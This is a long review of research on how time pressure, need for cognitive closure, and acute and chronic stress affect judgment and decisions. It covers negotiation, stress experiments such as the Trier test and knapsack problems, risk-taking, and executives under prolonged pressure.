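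Kruglanski and Freund also predicted that time pressure would affect people who feared evaluation more than people who didn't. This makes sense because someone with no reason to be careful won't do much with extra time. The prediction also implies that accountability helps less when people have no time to act on it, which fits the grading result.

These experiments were small. The 344 participants were divided among every combination of time pressure, accountability, and name or order, so each combination had fewer than 20 people on average. But later work points the same way. Freund, Kruglanski and Shpitzajzen (*The Freezing and Unfreezing of Impressional Primacy*, 1985) found the same pattern for first impressions when they raised the fear of error by stressing how a mistake would harm the person being judged. Jamieson and Zanna found in 1989 that time pressure led people with negative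 stereotypes of women in management to rate female applicants' resumes lower. Chiu and colleagues gave Chinese and American participants a story about escaping cattle. Under little time pressure, the two groups explained it similarly, but in a hurry the Chinese gave more weight to the character of a herd and the Americans to that of a single bull.

A high need for closure doesn't always make people rely on the first information they receive, though. Richter and Kruglanski found in 1998 that when people learn only afterward that they have to make a judgment, it makes them rely on the latest information, because that is freshest in memory. A board member who reads a stack of reports with no question in mind, and then has to vote on the spot, may rely most on the last one.

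### Dissenters and dominant members

In a group, the person delaying an answer is often the one who disagrees. In 1991, Kruglanski and Webster studied how group members react to dissenters as a decision deadline approaches and when the room is noisy. Roets (2007), in *The need for closure concept disclosed*, cites their work as evidence that a need for closure makes people think worse of dissenters. He also cites a 2003 report by Pierro and colleagues that groups with a high need for closure prefer autocratic leadership.

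Together these findings suggest that, under time pressure, group members face worse consequences for disagreeing and one member has more influence. The lawsuit experiment suggests this would do most harm when members arrive without opinions, because whoever speaks first and most confidently may settle the matter. If they arrive with differing opinions, a deadline could instead produce deadlock. Real committees also have ranks, and their members remember past disagreements, so a junior member may keep quiet even without a deadline.

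### Negotiating against the clock

De Dreu (2003), in *Time pressure and closing of the mind in negotiation*, applied the theory to bargaining. He argued that time pressure makes negotiators less willing to process information carefully, so they rely on rules of thumb when making demands and reach fewer integrative agreements, in which both sides gain by conceding on issues that matter less to them. He reported two studies of these effects.

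Time pressure also makes agreement more likely. *The Impact of Time Pressure in Negotiation* (1998), a meta-analysis, found that it increased concessions and cooperation, especially when the deadline was near or the issues were simple. The effect was weaker against a tough opponent. In *Negotiating interests or values and reaching integrative agreements* (2004), negotiators got stuck early more often when time pressure was low. They showed little integrative behavior at first, but getting stuck prompted them to change their approach. A deadline can therefore prevent a deadlock that would have helped negotiators, and this harm shows up in the content of agreements, not their number. De Dreu (2014) advised institutions to provide low-pressure settings because integrative agreements take so much mental effort.

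### Less motivation or less capacity?

Every result so far has a simpler explanation. People in a hurry may want to consider later information but be unable to. Researchers can't separate willingness from ability just by imposing a deadline, because a deadline could affect both. Roets points out that different researchers have used time pressure to represent stress, task difficulty or motivation.

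Roets and Van Hiel, in *Impaired performance as a source of reduced energy investment in judgment*, tested whether impaired performance comes before reduced effort or after it. They showed 103 students a digit for a twentieth of a second, and the students could see it again as often as they asked before naming it. One group worked normally, one heard a loud continuous tone, and one was told to answer as fast as possible. Noise and time pressure had such similar effects that the researchers combined those two groups.

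In the first half of the task, these students asked for about as many looks as the others but got 89.2% of the digits right, compared with 96.6% for the others. They started asking for fewer looks only in the second half. This order fits a loss of capacity better than an early wish to be done. In terms of the drift-diffusion model, they learned less from each look, and only later lowered the amount of evidence they required. Students who did worse at first also cut back more later, and this accounted for roughly a quarter of the effect on looking. However, the researchers did not assign early accuracy at random, and nothing was at stake in the task.

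Deadlines seem to do more than make people want an answer, because hurried people behave differently from people who always want one. In *Determinants of task performance and invested effort*, Roets, Van Hiel, Cornelis and colleagues (2008) found that time pressure and noise reduced both effort and performance, while a high score on a need-for-closure questionnaire did not reduce both. They concluded that time pressure and noise also use up mental resources.

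A third approach is to create the wish for a quick answer without a deadline. In *Two routes to closure*, Kossowska, Bukowski and Czarnek (2014) did this by telling some students that intelligent people respond quickly. On a simple attention task, this message and a real time limit had similar effects, and both seemed to help students ignore distractions. But in 2013, Bukowski and colleagues had found that the effects differed on a harder task, reasoning about social relations. A time limit made people stop reasoning too early and make more mistakes, especially when the crucial information came late. The wish to answer quickly made them favor information that fitted what they already believed.

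A committee needs more time to consider evidence that arrives late, or needs to place it earlier on the agenda, but more time may do little if the members would rather not believe the evidence.

### How firm the results are

Several laboratories have found, in quite different tasks, that hurried people rely more on early information and familiar categories, so the finding is fairly solid. It is unclear how large the effect is outside those tasks. Nobody seems to have repeated the 1983 experiments with the original materials and a large sample, and much of the supporting work comes from Kruglanski and his collaborators.

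The need-for-closure explanation is less secure than the finding itself. Many studies measure the need for closure with a questionnaire, and *Psychometric Properties of the Need for Cognitive Closure Scale* (2025) reports that critics found the original version's items correlated weakly and seemed to measure more than one thing. Kemmelmeier (2015), in *The closed-mindedness that wasn't*, argues that researchers have been too quick to assume that people who score high on such scales ignore information that contradicts their beliefs. Freezing after a deadline has passed has the weakest support, because the 1983 experiments tested only judgments made under pressure.

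In February 1999, four New York police officers fired 41 shots at Amadou Diallo, an unarmed West African immigrant, and killed him. Kruglanski has applied the theory to this case, suggesting that darkness, fatigue and urgency made the officers seize on a stereotype of Black men as dangerous. That may be right, but fear for their lives might have been enough to make them fire, and a case like this can't show which explanation is correct.

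### Accountability as a counterweight

Accountability is the most promising way in this research to offset the need for a quick answer, with some support beyond the 1983 experiments. In three studies, Kossowska, Bukowski and colleagues, in *Self-image threat decreases stereotyping*, found that people with a high need for closure relied less on stereotypes after negative feedback or after imagining an immoral act of their own. In the third study, a fear of being wrong explained the effect. Schaller and colleagues had people judge two groups' intelligence from puzzle scores, which were misleading unless people noticed that one group's puzzles were harder. Expecting to explain their judgments to someone else helped people with a high need for structure, a trait closely related to the need for closure, but only on some measures.

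*Effects of Time Pressure and Accountability to Constituents on Negotiation* reports that time pressure made negotiators less competitive when they were bargaining only for themselves, and that the effect was different when they had constituents to answer to. A negotiator who knows what the constituents want has a particular answer to defend, and so has less reason to keep an open mind. Kruglanski notes that fear of being wrong can also make people hold on more tightly to an answer if it comes from a source they trust completely.

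The way people are asked to be careful probably also matters. *Time Pressure Undermines Performance More Under Avoidance Than Approach Motivation* (2013) reports that time pressure harms performance more when people are trying to avoid a bad result than when they are trying to achieve a good one. Warning people on the last afternoon before a deadline that they must not make a mistake could therefore make their decision worse.

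## Acute stress in the laboratory

Noise and time limits are rough substitutes for stress. Both can use up people's attention, but neither reliably raises heart rate and cortisol the way a real threat does. To study stress itself, experimenters have to make volunteers feel threatened without harming them, and most do this by asking them to give a speech.

### The Trier Social Stress Test

Psychologists at the University of Trier, in Germany, introduced the standard procedure for inducing acute stress in 1993. It has three parts of about five minutes each. In *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity*, Doroc, Yadav and Murawski (2025) used it on 42 people, mostly university students. Participants first made notes for a speech persuading a hiring panel to give them their dream job. The experimenters then took away the notes and sent each person into another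 room to give the speech to two "experts" in lab coats, who were really colleagues of the researchers. *Stressed and rushed?* (Doroc, 2026) reports that the experts filmed the speech and did not smile, nod or answer questions. Finally, the participants counted down aloud from 2,047 in steps of 17, starting again whenever they made a mistake.

The test combines the two conditions that raised cortisol most in Dickerson and Kemeny's analysis, being judged and being unable to succeed. On another day, the same participants did a calm version in which they talked about their hobbies and counted up from 0 in steps of 15, with nobody watching.

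Other researchers use the cold pressor test, in which people hold a hand in near-freezing water, though it usually produces a smaller cortisol response. Some combine the two methods. Dreyer, Stephen and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Decision Making Under Stressful Conditions*, had students describe their own death to a camera and two judges, do the subtraction, and then put an arm in cold water.

Doroc and colleagues checked whether the speech had caused stress by taking five saliva samples per session to measure cortisol, recording sweating and pupil size, and asking people how they felt. They summarized each person's cortisol response as the area between the cortisol curve and the person's starting level, so a long, moderate rise can count as much as a short, steep one.

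The measures did not agree very well. Cortisol, negative feelings and pupil size all rose after the speech, but people sweated about as much in the calm session. The correlation between the cortisol response and people's own stress ratings was only 0.11. After removing one person with abnormal cortisol levels, Doroc and colleagues classed 27 of the other 41 as "cortisol responders", meaning that their cortisol rose at least 1.5 nanomoles per liter above its starting level and was higher than in the calm session. Their main results are about these 27. This is reasonable for studying what happens when cortisol rises, but the results may not describe a typical person on a stressful day.

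### Narrowed attention and the inverted U

In 1959 the psychologist J. A. Easterbrook proposed that emotional arousal reduces the range of cues that people use. People stop using irrelevant cues first, so moderate arousal can improve performance by removing distractions. With more arousal, they start to miss cues that matter, and performance suffers sooner on tasks that depend on many cues. Sullenberger's narrowed field of perception fits this account. This narrowing resembles filtration under a time limit, except that the person doesn't choose what to drop.

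Easterbrook's account implies an inverted U, with performance best at moderate arousal. Popular advice about stress often treats this curve as a law and credits it to Robert Yerkes and John Dodson. In 1908 they used electric shocks of different strengths to train mice to tell a white box from a black one. The mice learned fastest with medium shocks when the boxes were hard to tell apart, and with stronger shocks when the difference was obvious. The experiment measured how quickly mice learn from punishment, which is very different from how well people make decisions under stress.

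The inverted-U curve relating arousal to performance is also too easy to confirm. If stress improves performance, researchers can say people were on the left side of the curve, and if it harms performance, they can say people were on the right. A real test needs at least three levels of arousal on the same task and a way to predict where performance will peak. Most experiments compare one stressed group with one calm group, and two levels can't show a curve.

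Dreyer and colleagues describe one study that did find an inverted U. Women chose most safely in the card task with profitable and losing decks when their cortisol had risen moderately, but men did not show this pattern. Dreyer and colleagues therefore predicted that stressed women with a small rise in cortisol would choose more safely than women with a large one. Instead, they found that in both sexes the people whose cortisol rose most chose most safely. Their stress groups had only 20 men and 20 women before they split them by cortisol, so this isn't strong evidence against the inverted U either.

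Research on attention has mostly not supported Easterbrook's proposal. If moderate stress removes distractions, stressed people should be better at ignoring irrelevant information. Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas (2016), in *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, pooled the available experiments and found that stressed people were slightly worse at this (by 0.21 standard deviations) but better at stopping themselves from making a habitual response (by 0.30). Dang (2017), in a commentary also called *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that Shields and colleagues had sorted the tasks into these two groups wrongly. Shields (2017), in *Response*, defended the sorting as based on earlier research. Until researchers agree on which tasks measure selective attention, they can't settle whether stress improves it.

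Doroc and colleagues also tracked people's eyes. Under stress, people looked at 0.1 more items per problem and spent about four milliseconds less on each visit. These differences are tiny, and the second disappeared in a more careful analysis. But they point toward a wider, shallower search, whereas Easterbrook's idea predicts a narrower one.

None of this rules out narrowing in the first seconds of an emergency. Doroc's participants began their task after the speech, when cortisol was rising and the fast response was dying down.

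### A knapsack problem under stress

To study decision quality, researchers need a task whose right answer doesn't depend on taste. Doroc and colleagues used the knapsack problem. Each problem has eight items, a weight limit and a target value, and the question is whether any combination of items stays within the limit and reaches the target. The example below is one of theirs, with a limit of 80 kg and a target of $158.

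| Item | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight (kg) | 21 | 9 | 8 | 32 | 48 | 7 | 30 | 46 |
| Value ($) | 18 | 49 | 14 | 7 | 33 | 37 | 47 | 19 |

B, F and G together weigh 46 kg and are worth $133. Adding A makes 67 kg and $151, which is $7 short. Adding C as well makes 75 kg and $165, so the answer is yes.

A person can prove a yes by finding one combination that works, but to be sure of a no, they have to rule out all 256 combinations or find an argument that covers them. Participants couldn't move or highlight anything on the screen, so they had to keep running totals in their heads.

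The closer the target is to the best possible total, the harder the problem. Doroc and colleagues measured this by dividing the gap between the two by the total value of all the items. Here the best total is $165, the gap is $7 and the items are worth $224, so the ratio is 0.03. With a target of $142, the ratio would be 0.10 and the problem would be easy, because B, C, F and G come to $147. Half of the problems had ratios of about 0.03 and half had ratios of about 0.10. The answer was yes for half of the problems in each group.

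Participants solved 72 problems in each session. They had up to 40 seconds to think about each one and three more to answer, and earned 70 Australian cents for each correct answer. The 27 responders got 90% of the easy problems and 69% of the hard ones right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Stress made the responders slightly less accurate. Their accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 3.1) for each standard deviation of extra cortisol response, or about one more wrong answer over 72 problems. They lost about as much accuracy on easy problems as on hard ones, although Doroc and colleagues had expected most of the harm on hard ones. In the full sample of 41, the loss was mainly on hard problems, but only with one of the three stress measures the researchers tried.

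They then noticed that participants had used the full 40 seconds on 36% of the problems, and analyzed these separately. On these problems, a cortisol response one standard deviation larger was associated with a loss of 4.5 points (interval 2.0 to 6.9). On the rest, the loss was 0.7 points and not statistically significant.

People who ran out of time without finding a combination had to guess whether one existed, and stress seems to have pushed them toward guessing no. On problems that had a solution, stressed people got 83% right when they finished early and 57% when they ran out of time. Some of that drop has nothing to do with stress, because people run out of time on the problems they find difficult, but the drop was 18 points larger than in the calm session. On problems without a solution, guessing no more often helped, and accuracy rose by 7 points on the same comparison. If this carries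 over to other decisions, stressed people who run out of time will tend to conclude that there is no good option when they haven't found one yet.

The time-pressure result is still very uncertain. Doroc and colleagues did not register their analysis plan in advance, and they thought of the time-pressure analysis only after seeing the data. The experiment also didn't vary time pressure, because the 40-second limit was the same in both sessions. Stress made people slightly more likely to use all the time, so the problems on which they ran out of time may differ between the stressed and calm sessions. Doroc and colleagues checked for this and found no significant difference in the kinds of problems involved. The largest gap, though, was 4.3 points more time-outs on hard problems that had a solution, and accuracy fell on problems that had a solution.

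The sample was also small and unusually healthy. Participants were 18 to 35 years old, took no medication and were not going through a stressful period. These criteria keep chronic stress out of the results but exclude many people who make important decisions. Doroc wrote in January 2026 that follow-up studies were under way to test the finding.

### Working memory and mental flexibility

The errors probably occur because stress makes it harder to keep running totals in working memory, the ability to keep information in mind and update it. In a standard test of working memory, people hear a string of letters and say whether each one matches the letter they heard, for instance, three places back.

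Shields and colleagues pooled 34 studies of stress and working memory, with 1,353 people in total. Stress lowered performance by 0.20 standard deviations, so about 58% of unstressed people do better than the average stressed person. The loss was 0.30 standard deviations on tasks that required people to hold a lot in mind and a negligible 0.05 on the others. The knapsack problem, with its eight weights and eight values, belongs with the demanding tasks.

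Cognitive flexibility, the ability to switch from one rule to another, also declined. In a typical test, people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning, such as from color to shape, and keep making mistakes if they stick to the old rule. The average decline was 0.30 standard deviations, but this estimate comes from only six studies with 280 people, so the true decline could be anywhere from trivial to more than half a standard deviation.

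Both findings make sense for someone who has to revise a plan. A stressed manager might follow a familiar procedure well but be slower to notice that it no longer fits. A flight crew that keeps working through the wrong checklist makes the same kind of error, though six laboratory studies can't show that stress is the cause in any particular case.

Cortisol doesn't seem to explain these losses. In the pooled studies, a larger cortisol response did not predict worse working memory. Shields and colleagues also compared the effects of stress with those of cortisol given as a drug. Even a fairly small dose of 10 mg raises cortisol four to five times as much as a stressful event does, but the drug had practically no effect on flexibility. It impaired working memory at first and improved it after about an hour, whereas the harm from stress grew over time. Something else in the stress response must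 be involved, possibly the delayed inflammation that follows stress. The cortisol response in the knapsack experiment may therefore only have indicated who was most stressed.

### Planning and simple learning

If stress mainly reduces working memory, it should harm decisions that require thinking ahead but not those that only require repeating what worked before. Ross Otto and colleagues tested this at New York University, in an experiment described in Science News' *When stressed, the brain goes 'cheap'*. They gave 56 people a working memory test, then had half put a hand in icy water and the other half in room-temperature water. Everyone then did a two-step task.

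In the first step, people choose between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second screen, where people can win money, but occasionally leads to the other option's screen. Suppose the left option usually leads to a green screen, but this time it leads to a blue one and the person wins. Someone who learns simply from reward will choose left again because left came before a win, while someone who plans will choose right because it usually leads to the blue screen. Psychologists call the first approach model-free and the second model-based, because only the second uses a mental model of how the task works.

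Otto and colleagues found that people with a stronger stress response planned less, but their simple learning was unaffected. People with better working memory were largely protected from this effect on planning.

Later experiments have not always found the same effects. *Stress enhances model-free reinforcement learning only after negative outcome* (2017) reports that stress left planning unchanged in a similar task but changed simple learning, making people more likely to avoid an option that had just turned out badly. In *Does Acute Stress Impact Declarative and Procedural Learning?* (2020), people learned to sort items into categories as well under stress as without it, whether feedback came immediately or after a delay. When conditions change quickly, stress may weaken both kinds of learning.

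A related claim, once popular, is that stress makes people fall back on habit. Forbes, Nitschke and colleagues (2024) note in *No effects of acute stress on monetary delay discounting* that a recent attempt to replicate this effect failed. Stress plausibly reduces planning, particularly in people with weaker working memory, but the evidence comes from a few small experiments that contradict each other.

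### Risk under stress

Katrin Starcke and Matthias Brand (2016) pooled 32 studies of stress and decision-making, with 1,829 people. According to Dreyer and colleagues, Starcke and Brand found that stressed people took more risks, but almost entirely in tasks where taking risks was a bad idea. Stress increased risk-taking by 0.26 standard deviations in those tasks and 0.01 in the others.

People under stress may seem to take more risks only because they make more mistakes, as with deadlines in Olschewski and Rieskamp's experiments. They could also be more strongly attracted to large rewards, and the pooled figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

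Parslow and Rose (2022), in *Stress and risk*, tried to separate them directly. They preregistered their plan and assigned 194 people to a group version of the Trier test or to a calm condition. About 35 minutes after the test began, participants worked through lists of choices between two coin tosses. Only one payoff changed from one choice to the next, making the riskier toss steadily more attractive, so anyone who switched to the riskier toss and then switched back had made a mistake.

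After Parslow and Rose accounted for these errors, stress had no significant effect on people's taste for risk. A further, unplanned analysis supported the finding of no overall effect. Women seemed slightly more cautious under stress, but this comparison was also unplanned. The experiment had a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.47 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed one of 0.2.

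The 16 earlier studies they list had mixed results. Five found no effect, five found more risk-taking in at least some people or conditions, three found less, and three found both. One of the studies that found both reported that people were more cautious five and 18 minutes after the stress but took more risks after 28 minutes. Only two of the 16 took any account of errors.

Results are no clearer for tasks where people have to discover the odds themselves. *Effects of Acute Stress on Decision Making* reports that the Trier test led 56 students to make worse choices in the card task with profitable and losing decks. But in the experiment by Dreyer and colleagues, the unstressed students chose worse than the stressed students whose cortisol had risen a lot. The students in that experiment also joined a staged online chatroom, where actors invited them to meet in person. The stressed students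 with a small rise in cortisol were more likely than unstressed ones to accept or suggest a meeting. Agreeing to meet a new acquaintance can be seen as reckless or sociable, and Dreyer and colleagues argue that the risk was worth taking.

### Money now or money later

Stress is often thought to make people impatient. Researchers usually test this with choices such as €20 now or €40 in a month. They describe people's choices with the formula SV = A / (1 + kD), where A is the amount, D is the delay, SV is what the delayed amount is worth to the person today, and k measures impatience. Someone who finds €20 now and €40 in a month equally attractive has a k of 1 per month, since 40 / (1 + 1) = 20. Someone who would wait a month for €25 rather than take €20 now has a k of at most 0.25 per month.

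Forbes and colleagues pooled 11 studies that induced acute stress, giving 14 comparisons with a calm condition. The average effect was 0.18 standard deviations toward patience, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.57 toward patience to 0.20 toward impatience. The title says "no effects", but the interval is also consistent with a moderate increase in patience. It rules out a large increase in impatience, which many people would expect. Neither the kind of stressor nor paying people for their choices made a detectable difference.

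An earlier meta-analysis, from 2014, found that stress was associated with a considerably stronger preference for immediate money, but most of its studies did not induce stress. Many used questionnaires about people's lives, including recent strain and adverse experiences. People under chronic strain may be short of money and so have good reason to want it now, which makes the older result weak evidence about the effects of an hour of stress.

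Stressed people may still neglect long-term rewards when they have to discover those rewards for themselves. Yang, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *Trait Anxiety Leads to "Better" Performance?*, found that stressed men chose options with better long-term rewards less often in an uncertain task. In the studies that Forbes and colleagues pooled, participants saw the amounts and dates on the screen. Learning which option is better over time takes memory and attention, so people who fail to learn it may not be impatient.

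### Small effects and small experiments

The most dependable result here is that acute stress reduces working memory on demanding tasks, because dozens of studies mostly agree on it. The effect is small, however. Many of the contradictions in other results are what we should expect from small studies of small effects. Shields and colleagues calculated that an experiment needs 330 people for an 80% chance of detecting the average effect on flexibility, and 688 for the average effect on selective attention. Most experiments have had fewer than 100.

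Small samples also exaggerate the effects they detect. With 56 people in two equal groups, a difference has to exceed half a standard deviation to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, the result can be significant only if chance makes the measured difference more than twice as large. Shields and colleagues found little sign that journals were publishing only positive results, but their test isn't good at detecting this with so few studies. The 4.5-point loss in the knapsack experiment may well shrink in a larger replication. Doroc and colleagues tested everyone both with and without stress, which makes better use of a small sample, but they had not planned to look for their most interesting finding.

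More severe stress may do more harm than these averages suggest. Shields and colleagues graded stressors from 0 to 4 and found that the harm to working memory grew by about 0.13 standard deviations with each grade. The Trier test is graded 3, while grade 4 includes a 90-minute exposure to severe cold and an hour as a mock prisoner of war. Few studies use stressors that severe, and researchers cannot ethically make volunteers believe that 155 people are about to die.

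Most laboratory studies of stress test people after the unpleasant part is over, which could make the stress more harmful to decisions than stress in a real emergency. One leading theory is that stress draws attention toward the threat and away from everything else. In the knapsack experiment, the speech was already over, so thinking about it could only distract people from the task. For a pilot whose engines have failed, the threat is also the problem to be solved, so some of the attention it draws goes to the decision. Giora Keinan's experiment is closer to a real emergency because people faced the prospect of electric shocks while they were deciding.

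## Long-term pressure on executives

An executive whose company is fighting a rival may be under pressure for years, while a stress experiment lasts only an hour or two. The small loss of working memory found in experiments could become serious over that time, or the executive could get used to the pressure and lose very little.

A year of pressure differs from hundreds of speech tests in a row because cortisol tends to fall as stress continues. Executives also have more control than a volunteer giving a speech, since they can hire people, delegate or change the plan.

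Lost sleep probably puts executives at a disadvantage compared with volunteers in a 15-minute test, who lose none. Sherman, Lee and colleagues, in *Leadership is associated with lower levels of stress* (2012), found that people who managed others had slept 6.8 hours the night before, compared with 7.5 hours for people who didn't. How sleep and stress combine is less clear. In a diary study, *Sleep/wake regularity influences how stress shapes executive function*, stressful events made people with very regular sleep worse at ignoring negative information but had no effect on working memory.

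Practice probably helps executives less than it helped students choosing among gambles, because executives rarely make the same kind of choice over and over.

Selection makes it difficult to compare executives with other people. In a 1958 experiment, monkeys that could control whether they received electric shocks developed more ulcers than monkeys that couldn't. Many people concluded that responsibility makes leaders ill, but the experimenters had picked the more emotionally reactive monkeys for the "executive" role. Human executives, by contrast, are probably selected for good health. *CEO Stress, Aging, and Death*, by Borgschulte, Guenzel and colleagues, cites research showing that Scandinavian boards consider health when they appoint and retain chief executives.

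Finally, a volunteer faces the panel alone, while most executives can turn to colleagues, advisers and family. *No Detectable Effects of Chronic Stress on Moral Decision-Making Are Found* (Zou, Wu and Liu, 2025) cites earlier work in which social support weakened the harm from stress.

### Chronic stress and decision quality

*Does perceived chronic stress really impair decision-making capacity?* (2026) reports the most direct test so far, an online experiment with a preregistered analysis plan and 355 adults broadly representative of the US population. Participants rated the chronic stress in their lives, took tests of five cognitive abilities and solved knapsack problems of varying difficulty. Within the normal range of stress, people who felt more stressed did no worse on the cognitive tests or the knapsack problems, even the demanding ones.

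In analyses chosen after seeing the data, the researchers found hints that young adults, people with a university education and people who process information slowly may be more vulnerable. Most executives have degrees, so the education finding would matter for them if it were confirmed. But checking many subgroups usually produces a few apparent effects by chance.

The experiment also measured how stressed people felt rather than making them more stressed. People who cope badly with stress may avoid demanding jobs, which would leave many resilient people in the highly stressed group and hide the harm. This is hard to fix because researchers can't randomly assign people to a stressful year. An executive in a serious crisis may also be well outside the normal range of stress.

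Zou and colleagues also found that chronic stress had no effect on how people respond to moral dilemmas, such as whether to divert a train so that it kills one person instead of five. An earlier study of 197 students had concluded that chronically stressed people were more inclined to do nothing. Zou and colleagues reanalyzed its data using the students' full ratings instead of reducing each one to yes or no. The correlation between stress and willingness to act went from −0.15 to −0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. That change is too small to refute the original finding. But in their own preregistered survey of 208 people in China, the correlation was 0.11, so people under more stress were, if anything, slightly more willing to act.

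### Eight days of raised cortisol

Researchers can't expose people to years of stress in an experiment, but they can raise their cortisol. The idea came from Coates and Herbert (2008), in *Endogenous steroids and financial risk taking on a London trading floor*, who took saliva samples from 17 male traders over eight days. The traders' cortisol rose when their own results varied more and when the market was more volatile. Their average daily cortisol rose 68% over the period, although National Geographic's *Testosterone-fuelled traders make higher profits* notes that the market was unusually calm.

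In *Cortisol shifts financial risk preferences* (2014), Coates, Kandasamy, Hardy and colleagues then tested how such a rise affects people's choices. Of their 36 volunteers, 28 took hydrocortisone, the drug form of cortisol, for eight days and a placebo for another eight, in random order. The other eight volunteers took a placebo both times. The drug raised cortisol by 69%, almost exactly the increase seen in the traders. At the start and end of each period, the volunteers chose between pairs of lotteries, with a chance to win real money.

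Kandasamy and colleagues described each person's attitude to risk with a number *r*. In the simplest version of such a model, winning £x is worth x^r. Someone with an *r* of 1 cares only about the average payoff, and a lower *r* means more dislike of risk. A coin toss for £100 or nothing is worth the same as a certain payment of £100 × 0.5^(1/r). After eight days of raised cortisol, *r* fell from 0.50 to 0.35, which lowers the value of the coin toss from £25 to £14. A single dose on the first day more than tripled cortisol but had no significant effect, so experiments on short-term stress would not have predicted the eight-day result.

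The effect is very large for an experiment of this size and may well shrink in a replication. The volunteers also had raised cortisol without anything to worry about. Ceccato, Kudielka and Schwieren (2016), in *Increased Risk Taking in Relation to Chronic Stress in Adults*, warn against equating a course of cortisol with chronic stress, and their own results went in the opposite direction. Among 195 young adults, those who reported more chronic stress took slightly more risks with money. Cortisol in hair, which builds up over months, did not predict risk-taking in the 51 people who gave a sample.

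Other drug studies have also had conflicting results. The review *Do stress hormones influence choice?* lists experiments in which cortisol-type drugs increased risk-taking, reduced it or left it about the same.

### Would stressed executives launch too early?

If long periods of raised cortisol make people more cautious, as Kandasamy and colleagues found, stress hormones would push company leaders to delay product launches. They would not explain the recklessness people usually worry about, in which competition leads companies to launch products before they are ready. That would need a different explanation, such as incentives, overconfidence or too little time to test.

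However, the volunteers could see which lottery was safer, and an executive often can't. If a rival is about to release a similar product, launching on schedule may feel safer than waiting, especially if the loss of customers seems certain and a serious fault seems unlikely. A more cautious executive might then launch sooner. The experiment shows how much people will pay to avoid risk, but not which option an executive under pressure would consider riskier.

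The evidence from real executives also points toward caution. Mannor, Wowak and colleagues (2016), in *Heavy lies the crown?*, studied 154 major strategic decisions by 84 top executives of large organizations. They interviewed the executives, surveyed their teams, and asked spouses and friends how anxious the executives were about their jobs, so they didn't have to rely on the executives' own accounts. More anxious executives took fewer strategic risks, especially when things were going well. (The university's press release, Gilroy (2015), in *CEO job anxiety strongly impacts judgment and decision-making, researchers find*, says the effect was stronger when the organization was struggling, but the published abstract says the reverse.)

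In bad times, the anxious executives also surrounded themselves with close supporters. This may do more harm than their caution. Groups under time pressure tend to think badly of dissenters, and an executive who has chosen only loyal advisers may hear no dissent at all. Still, anxiety may not be what changed the executives' decisions, because those in turbulent markets were more anxious, and a turbulent market can be a good reason to take fewer risks.

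### Leaders' stress and health

Leaders may be less stressed than non-leaders. Sherman and colleagues compared 148 people who managed others, many of them government officials and military officers on a Harvard course, with 65 who didn't. The leaders' cortisol was about half a standard deviation lower, and they reported less anxiety. Differences in age, sex, education, income and mood did not explain the gap.

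In a second group, made up entirely of leaders, those with more power had lower cortisol and less anxiety. A greater sense of control seemed to explain this, though the evidence was stronger for anxiety than for cortisol. But calm people may be more likely to become leaders. Most of these leaders also probably had secure positions, because organizations in turmoil rarely send staff on executive courses. And Sherman and colleagues measured control by asking about relationships, such as whether people could get others to listen to them, which doesn't cover control over outside events such as a rival's release date.

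Chief executives seem to age faster and die sooner when their industry gets into trouble. Borgschulte and colleagues used a neural network to estimate ages from 3,002 photographs of people who were running large US companies in 2006. After the financial crisis, chief executives in badly hit industries looked about a year older than those in other industries. In a separate sample of 1,900 chief executives, going through an industry slump raised the risk of death at any given age by 15%, which shortened life by about 1.1 years, roughly as much as smoking until the age of 30.

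Chief executives protected by 1980s US state laws that made hostile takeovers harder lived about two years longer on average. According to earlier studies that Borgschulte and colleagues cite, protected chief executives closed fewer plants but also opened fewer, and their companies' patents declined in number and quality. These results don't show that stress was improving decisions, because protection from takeovers also weakens the incentive to perform. They do make it hard to argue that reducing pressure always improves executives' decisions.

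### How managers adapt to a deadline

In *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, Maule and Summers (2016) asked 220 experienced managers and other professionals to describe a recent decision they had made under time pressure, and got usable answers from 209. The decisions included firing people, pricing bids and moving offices. Participants then rated how much they had used each of 37 ways of coping, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal). The answers fell into six groups.

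| Way of coping | What it includes | Average use |
|---|---|---|
| Working longer | Skipping breaks, staying late | 3.20 |
| Filtering | Looking only at the most important information | 3.07 |
| Relying on intuition | Using less information, following a gut feeling | 2.96 |
| Speeding up | Thinking and working faster | 2.70 |
| Involving others | Delegating, asking for advice | 2.70 |
| Challenging the deadline | Asking for more time, refusing the date | 1.81 |

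Laboratory experiments miss two of these methods, because volunteers can't stay late or hand the task to a colleague. Managers who filtered more also sped up more, whereas people in an earlier experiment by Maule and colleagues tended to do one or the other. Part of this link may come from some managers giving high ratings to everything.

Managers challenged the deadline much less than they used any other response. Maule and Summers couldn't tell whether the managers were unwilling to ask for more time or had no chance of getting it. The difference matters for a product launch, because the company often sets the date itself and could move it.

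The survey also tested the challenge-hindrance distinction from organizational psychology, which Jeffery LePine and colleagues examined in a 2005 meta-analysis. All work stressors cause strain, but some, including time pressure, can also motivate people and improve their performance. Such a stressor is a challenge to the extent that it helps people do well and a hindrance to the extent that it gets in their way.

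Maule and Summers found signs of both challenge and hindrance in managers' accounts of time pressure. One group of related answers, which reflected challenge, combined a better process than usual, more control, more confidence in the decision, and a belief that unlimited time would not have improved it. The hindrance group combined far too little time, more effort and a stronger feeling of pressure. The two groups were only weakly correlated (−0.16), so the same deadline could be both a challenge and a hindrance. Managers who scored high on challenge also felt more energetic and less tense, and relied a little less on intuition.

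Maule and Summers report these relationships but not the share of managers who found the pressure helpful. No one checked whether the decisions were better. A manager who remembers a deadline as helpful may have decided well, or may have stopped looking early and felt more confident as a result.

### Measuring executives' judgment over time

No study described here followed senior decision-makers through a long period of competition and measured how good their judgment was. Researchers have instead measured decision-makers' hormones, health, appetite for risk and opinions of their own decisions. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Under pressure* (2026), scientists don't yet understand how continuing stress shapes even ordinary economic preferences.

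In *Executive Job Demands*, Ganster (2005) called for more precise measures of executives' decisions, based on correspondence and coherence. Correspondence is how well judgments match the facts, and coherence is how well those judgments fit together. An executive's prediction of a rival's launch date has good correspondence if it turns out to be right. An executive who is sure that a product will ship in June but expects testing to last until July is being incoherent, whatever happens later.

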